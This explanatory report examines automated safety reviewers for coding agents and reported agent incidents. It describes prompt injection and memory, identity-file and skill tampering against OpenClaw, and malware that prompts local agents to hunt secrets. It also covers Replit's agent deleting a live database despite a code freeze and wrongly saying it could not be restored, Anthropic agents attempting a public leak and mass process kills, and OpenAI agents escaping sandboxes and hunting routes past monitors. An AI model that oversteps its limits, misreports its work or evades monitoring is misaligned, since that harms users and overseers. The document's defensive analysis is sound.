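Ji and colleagues tested auto mode on tasks where the user's goal was clear but the limits of the agent's permission were not. BestHub reports that 93 of the 253 actions that changed something never reached the classifier, because Claude Code automatically allows edits to project files. Any harmful edits among them went through. The classifier wrongly blocked 9.2 per cent of harmless actions in low-risk tasks and 34.8 per cent in high-risk ones. Both rates are far above the 0.4 per cent in Anthropic's internal traffic, as one would expect from deliberately ambiguous tasks.

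Clear permission doesn't help if the reviewer can't tell what a command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine command that cleans up a project and rebuilds it. The project's own build file determines what "clean" means, so the command deletes only temporary files in one project but deletes the source code in another. A reviewer that judges only the text of the command can't tell the two cases apart.

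Caper is a system that runs each command in a sandbox first, records the effects and shows them to a reviewing model. If the model rejects the command, Caper restores the project to its earlier state. Its developers compared it with six existing systems, including Claude Code's auto mode. In 102 tasks where a tool secretly destroyed files, the existing systems allowed harm in 35.3 to 94.1 per cent of tasks, and Caper in 7.8 per cent. Each task also had a harmless version with the same request and command. Caper blocked 1 per cent of the harmless versions, whereas reviewers that relied on text tended to block both versions.

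Wu and colleagues wrote these 102 tasks to expose the weakness that Caper fixes, so the difference would be smaller in ordinary work. On a benchmark by other researchers, harm occurred in 6.7 per cent of tasks with Caper and in 14.8 to 21.2 per cent with the other systems. The figures for auto mode don't measure Anthropic's product as developers use it, because both the agent and the classifier ran on other companies' models. Caper can undo changes to files but can't recall a message that has already left the machine, so it keeps the network off during the trial run.

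### Attacks on a live OpenClaw agent

*Your Agent, Their Asset* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, the personal agent that many owners exposed to the internet early that year. The researchers gave it access to the files on a Mac Mini and to working Gmail and Stripe accounts that they controlled. Stripe was in test mode, so no real money moved. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent could do serious harm, such as emailing a passport scan to a stranger, refunding every recent customer or deleting its own workspace.

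The researchers first tried each scenario on an untouched agent, then tampered with the memory, identity files (including the owner's profile) and skills that OpenClaw keeps between sessions. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent carried out the harmful action without asking, averaged over five runs.

| What the researchers changed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
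|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% |
| Memory | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| Identity files | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% |
| Skills | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% |

The average success rate across the models rose from 24.6 per cent without tampering to between 64 and 74 per cent with tampering. Opus 4.6 was the most resistant, but its rate still more than tripled whichever part the researchers changed.

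Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure whenever the agent asked its owner for confirmation, so the reported success rates exclude attacks that would have succeeded if the owner had approved. The real rates would be higher for owners who approve out of habit.

The researchers tried three defences on Sonnet 4.5, the model on which tampering attacks succeeded most often. The best was a security skill that made the agent complete a checklist before acting. It cut the attack success rate to 17.5 per cent for tampered memory and 9.2 per cent for tampered identity files, but only to 63.8 per cent for tampered skills. A skill's script can run without the model reading it, so a checklist does little to stop it. Opus 4.6 carried out the harmful action in 3.3 per cent of attempts when the tampering was in a skill's written instructions and in 100 per cent when it was in a script.

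A separate measure was an instruction to the agent to wait for the owner's approval before changing its memory or identity files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87 to 5 per cent, but the share of legitimate changes fell too, from 100 to about 6 per cent. Wang and colleagues see this as a trade-off between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The measure also returns the decision to the owner, who would have to pick out the malicious changes from the ordinary ones, much as Anthropic's testers had to pick out one command.

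These success rates are much higher than those Trajectory Labs found, but most of Wang and colleagues' tests measured what happens after an attacker has altered the agent's stored files or skills, while Trajectory Labs tested whether outside content could take over the agent at all. The Claude models in the OpenClaw tests were also older, and no separate reviewer such as auto mode's classifier checked the agent's actions. The results show that tampering makes an agent much more dangerous, but they come from only 12 handwritten scenarios on one platform and don't measure how often owners suffer such attacks.

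### Is catching 89 per cent enough?

Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let through 11 per cent of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. He accepts that it is better than asking people to approve actions all day, and he would like to believe that Anthropic has solved prompt injection for Claude Code's users, but he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that the agent installs as an apparently normal step in running a project's tests. Caper's results support that concern, since existing reviewers did worst when the harm was hidden in the tool that a command ran.

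Both companies acknowledge that their automated reviewers do not guarantee safety. Anthropic says auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk", and Trębacz and colleagues say much the same about Auto-review.

Anthropic and OpenAI defend automated review on the grounds that many people would otherwise approve prompts out of habit or avoid them with bypass modes and broad rules. The argument is strong for these users, because a reviewer that misses one dangerous command in nine is much better than a person who misses six in seven, or no reviewer at all. It is weaker for developers who read and understand each request. The average from Anthropic's experiment doesn't show how well the most careful people do.

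How much the remaining 11 per cent matters depends on whether the danger comes from the agent's own mistakes or from an attacker. If an agent rarely makes dangerous mistakes, a reviewer that stops most of them prevents most of the damage, although at this rate six dangerous commands would give a slightly better than even chance that at least one gets through. Attackers are a bigger problem because they can keep trying until they find an attack that works, then use it against many people. A reviewer's average detection rate therefore gives little protection against them.

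Automated review may also lead people to use agents more. In the experiment, testers let through nearly eight times as many dangerous commands as auto mode did. If auto mode led developers to give their agents so much more work that the agents attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, about as many would get through as under human review. Nobody has measured whether this happens, but Anthropic promotes auto mode partly because it lets Claude work for hours without interruption.

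Willison's answer is to run agents without access to data or tools that a hijacker could use to cause harm. This protection doesn't depend on a person or a model recognising a bad command. It is harder to arrange for an agent that has to publish code or read customer records. None of these experiments compared it directly with automated review.

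## What reported incidents show

Incident reports describe agents working on live systems, whereas in controlled tests nothing real is usually at stake. The reports often include details about who gave the agents their access. But many come from people with an interest in how the incident is portrayed, such as an angry customer, a security researcher or a company that sells safeguards.

### Replit's agent and the production database

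Replit's agent builds and runs software from plain-language requests, so its users don't need to be programmers. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was nine days into building an app with the agent when it deleted the app's live database. The database contained records on 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies, according to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*.

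The agent could reach the live data because Replit used one database for both testing and real use. Lemkin did not know about this arrangement. He had declared a code freeze, a period when no changes are allowed, and by SaaStr's count had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. But the freeze existed only as instructions to the model, and Replit's software did not enforce it. The agent evidently needed no approval to run a destructive command.

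When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked on seeing empty query results. Many news reports repeated this, but it is poor evidence of the cause because a model will produce a plausible explanation whenever someone asks for one. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the database. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) quotes his 19 July post saying that the restore function had worked after all.

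The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* dismisses the affair as largely a social media storm and faults Lemkin for believing what the agent told him about recovery. That criticism of how he handled the aftermath is fair, but it doesn't excuse the deletion. Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said it "should never be possible".

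A separate production database would have prevented the loss. Within days, Replit began introducing one for every app, which narrows the agent's access. It also announced a planning-only mode, which narrows the agent's autonomy by letting it discuss changes with the user but not make them.

Replit's *Development and production* now describes an agent that cannot directly modify the production database and, for most apps, can only read a copy of it. The agent can still change the production database indirectly. If it removes a column from the test database, publishing the app removes that column from the production database too. Replit flags changes that could delete data and waits for the user's approval, so this protection depends on the user reading the warning.

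### The Nx package and the AI tools on developers' machines

Developers install Nx, a set of tools for building software, about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of it on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, where they stayed for four hours. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx team's own account, Strumpflohner explains how the attackers got in. They opened a pull request whose title contained shell commands. An automated check inserted the title into a script, which ran the commands with permission to write to the project's repository. The attackers used that permission to steal the token for publishing Nx packages.

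The malicious packages ran a script as soon as a developer installed them. The script searched the computer for sensitive data and uploaded what it found to a public GitHub repository. It also tried to use coding agents already on the machine by prompting them to list sensitive files. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* identifies these agents as Claude, Gemini and Amazon's Q.

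Okta's *The s1ngularity attack* reports that the attackers stole thousands of developers' credentials. They then used stolen credentials to make at least 6,700 private repositories public, according to CNCF TAG Security's *The Nx s1ngularity Attack Leading to Credentials Leak*.

The agents' role is harder to judge. Developers had installed the agents themselves, and an agent started from the command line can normally read whatever its user can. The user's saved permission mode offers little protection against malware, because a hostile script could start Claude Code with the bypass flag.

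But the script already had the developer's access and could have searched the files without any agent. Strumpflohner writes only that the script "attempted to use" the AI tools, and none of these accounts separates the secrets the agents found from those the script found alone. Although the case is strong evidence of what a compromised package can do, it is much weaker evidence that agents made the attack worse.

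Sandboxing the installation would have limited the theft, with or without an agent on the machine. Keeping keys and tokens out of plain text files, as Strumpflohner recommends, would also have limited it. The Nx team now requires a person to approve each release with a second login factor.

The attack also depended on an old default that gave automated jobs write permission. GitHub made read-only permission the default for new repositories in February 2023, but existing repositories, including Nx's, kept the old setting. Similarly, when Claude Code's default changed in August 2026, users who had saved bypass mode as their choice kept it.

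### Four OpenClaw cases, all from researchers

MITRE published its investigation of OpenClaw on 9 February 2026. The four cases in it date from the previous two weeks, and all are researchers' findings or demonstrations rather than attacks by criminals.

| Date in 2026 | Way in | What the researchers could do | Limit that would have helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 January | control panels open to the internet | take credentials and control the agent's container | a working login, or local connections only |
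| 26 January | a public skill with hidden instructions | run any code on the user's machine | a sandbox for skills |
| 1 February | a link to a malicious web page | control the agent and run commands on its host | a fix to the flaw in OpenClaw |
| 3 February | instructions hidden in a web page | control the agent from a remote server | no shell commands prompted by untrusted content |

Owners had given these agents their access, often by connecting email, chat and other accounts. OpenClaw did little to divide up that access. MITRE describes single agents that had full access to files, credentials and the network, and could delete files, use credentials or send data out without approval. Skills written by strangers ran with all of the agent's privileges.

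The attack of 1 February could also disable safeguards the owner had set. Once the victim clicked the link, the attacker could change OpenClaw's configuration, turn off confirmation requests even if the owner had chosen manual approval, and run commands outside the sandbox.

In the last case, the security company HiddenLayer built a web page that imitated the markers OpenClaw uses to control its model. The model treated the page's text as a genuine instruction and ran a script. The script added the attacker's instructions to the agent's future system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, so closing the page would not have ended the attack.

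The poisoned skill was part of a demonstration, not a theft. MITRE reports that it was downloaded more than 4,000 times in an hour. It also says the researchers exploited flaws in the marketplace to make the skill look trustworthy, so the figure may not represent 4,000 people.

MITRE labels some of the techniques, including data theft through an agent's tools, "realized" instead of "demonstrated". That label covers use elsewhere, so it does not show that anyone used the techniques against OpenClaw's owners. OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* reports active exploitation and data breaches in several countries, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and identifies no victim. Some owners probably suffered real attacks, given how many addresses were probing OpenClaw's usual port, but neither source documents one.

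### Three actions that Anthropic says auto mode stopped

Anthropic's staff use auto mode by default, and the August announcement describes three actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. Anthropic reported these near misses about its own product and provided no dates or logs.

In one incident, Claude tried to upload a report to an internal drive. When the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead. The classifier refused and asked the user what to do next. The agent could evidently reach a public site from a session that handled internal documents, so limiting its network access to company servers would also have stopped the leak.

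In the largest near miss, Claude attempted to kill processes across roughly 2,000 pods (small groups of containers that run together) during a long session on a computing cluster. It had also queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. Credentials limited to the agent's own jobs would have contained the damage. An approval prompt might have too, if the person had noticed how many pods the command covered.

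In the third case, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account. Auto mode caught the mismatch. Claude was working with the user's permissions, which presumably included the power to grant that role. If those permissions had covered granting only read-only roles, Claude could not have made the mistake.

Anthropic says that in each case Claude then found a safer way or checked with the user. The examples are believable, and they are unflattering to Claude, though not to auto mode. They show that agents at a company with unusual expertise in AI still had much more access than their tasks required. They are not enough to judge how well auto mode performs, because Anthropic chose three successes and gave no examples of harmful actions that got through.

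### Laboratories' own agents

Some of the best-known incidents of 2026 involved agents that AI companies were testing or training. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The test environment did not give the models direct internet access. The pre-release model involved was an internal research prototype that OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release and has since deactivated.

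The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents. These cases provide little evidence about the permissions that customers grant, because OpenAI chose the model, the task and the limits. The break-in happened because a limit failed, not because a developer had clicked "don't ask again".

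These incidents matter to anyone who relies on a sandbox. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent, in a training run, was supposed to search only a stored copy of the web. It found a gap in the internet address filter and reached a public chatbot, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI stopped that run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models until it had confirmed the fix and tested the system further. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* instead links the pause to agents that had probed government websites, and describes it as the second in three months.

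While many customers were letting agents do more, OpenAI took tools away from its own strongest models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI resumed training and "internal inference", meaning its own use of the models, on 1 October. The phrase "internal inference" suggests the pause applied to work inside OpenAI and not to customers using Codex. OpenAI barred internet access when training resumed, so the agents' access remained restricted after the pause.

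During the pause, OpenAI set teams of agents to attack its own research environment. They found previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it found no easy route to the internet that would also have hidden the agents from its monitors. But METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported a flaw from an earlier review that could have let hundreds of an agent's actions go unmonitored. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified the fixes.

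### Which failures the cases match

| Case | Closest failure mode | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Replit | destructive mistake | real deletion, data restored |
| Nx | malicious package | real theft and exposure of private code |
| OpenClaw, 25 January | exposed instance | researcher entered live systems |
| OpenClaw, 26 January | malicious skill | demonstration |
| OpenClaw, 1 February | stranger commands the agent | demonstration |
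| OpenClaw, 3 February | prompt injection | demonstration |
| Anthropic, public upload | action beyond the request | blocked, by the company's account |
| Anthropic, cluster deletion | destructive mistake | blocked, by the company's account |
| Anthropic, cloud role | action beyond the request | blocked, by the company's account |

Several cases fit more than one category of failure. Replit's agent made a destructive mistake and also did something its user had expressly forbidden. In the Nx attack, strangers gave instructions to developers' agents, though through malware on the machine rather than over an open connection.

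Only the Replit and Nx cases involved documented harm to users outside a laboratory or a researcher's demonstration, and neither involved prompt injection in the usual sense. This is weak evidence that injection is rare, because its effects can be hard to trace. A company would notice a deleted database immediately, but if it found its customer records for sale, it might never connect the theft to a hidden instruction in a bug report that an agent read weeks earlier.

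In the Replit case and all three Anthropic cases, the agent had more access than its task required, so narrower access would have prevented the incidents even if nobody was monitoring the agent.

### Why a count of incidents is not a rate

The number of reported incidents is the product of the number of agent runs, the share of runs that cause an incident, and the share of incidents that people report. Suppose agents run a million times in a month, one run in 100,000 causes an incident, and people report one incident in ten. That month has one report. If agents run five million times the next month and nothing else changes, there are five reports, even though each run is as safe as before.

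Codex's weekly users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, so incident reports could multiply because of growing use, even if no agent gained broader permissions. Reports could also stay level while agents became more dangerous, if people stopped reporting failures that no longer seemed new. Anthropic and OpenAI can count runs of their own products, but nobody has a total for all agents, and an OpenClaw agent on a rented server may not appear in any company's figures.

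Reporting is also very uneven. Lemkin was already posting about his project when the database disappeared, so the public learned of the deletion almost immediately. A company that loses a database and restores it has little reason to tell anyone. Security researchers publish their demonstrations promptly, and vendors choose which near misses to describe. The organisations that OpenAI contacted may never make their cases public.

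Incident databases can't correct for this, and they don't use a consistent unit. The OECD's monitor has one entry for Replit, which concerns a single database, and one for OpenClaw, which covers tens of thousands of exposed systems, so a simple count weights them equally. The descriptions can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), which is also AI-generated, refers to "permanent data loss", although Lemkin got his data back.

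Also counting near misses would repeat the problem in EY's survey, where a company with a filter could record incidents that a company without one would never notice. At Gusto, auto mode's classifier denied at least one action in about 10 per cent of Claude Code sessions between mid-May and early August. Anthropic doesn't say how many of those denials prevented harm and how many were false alarms.
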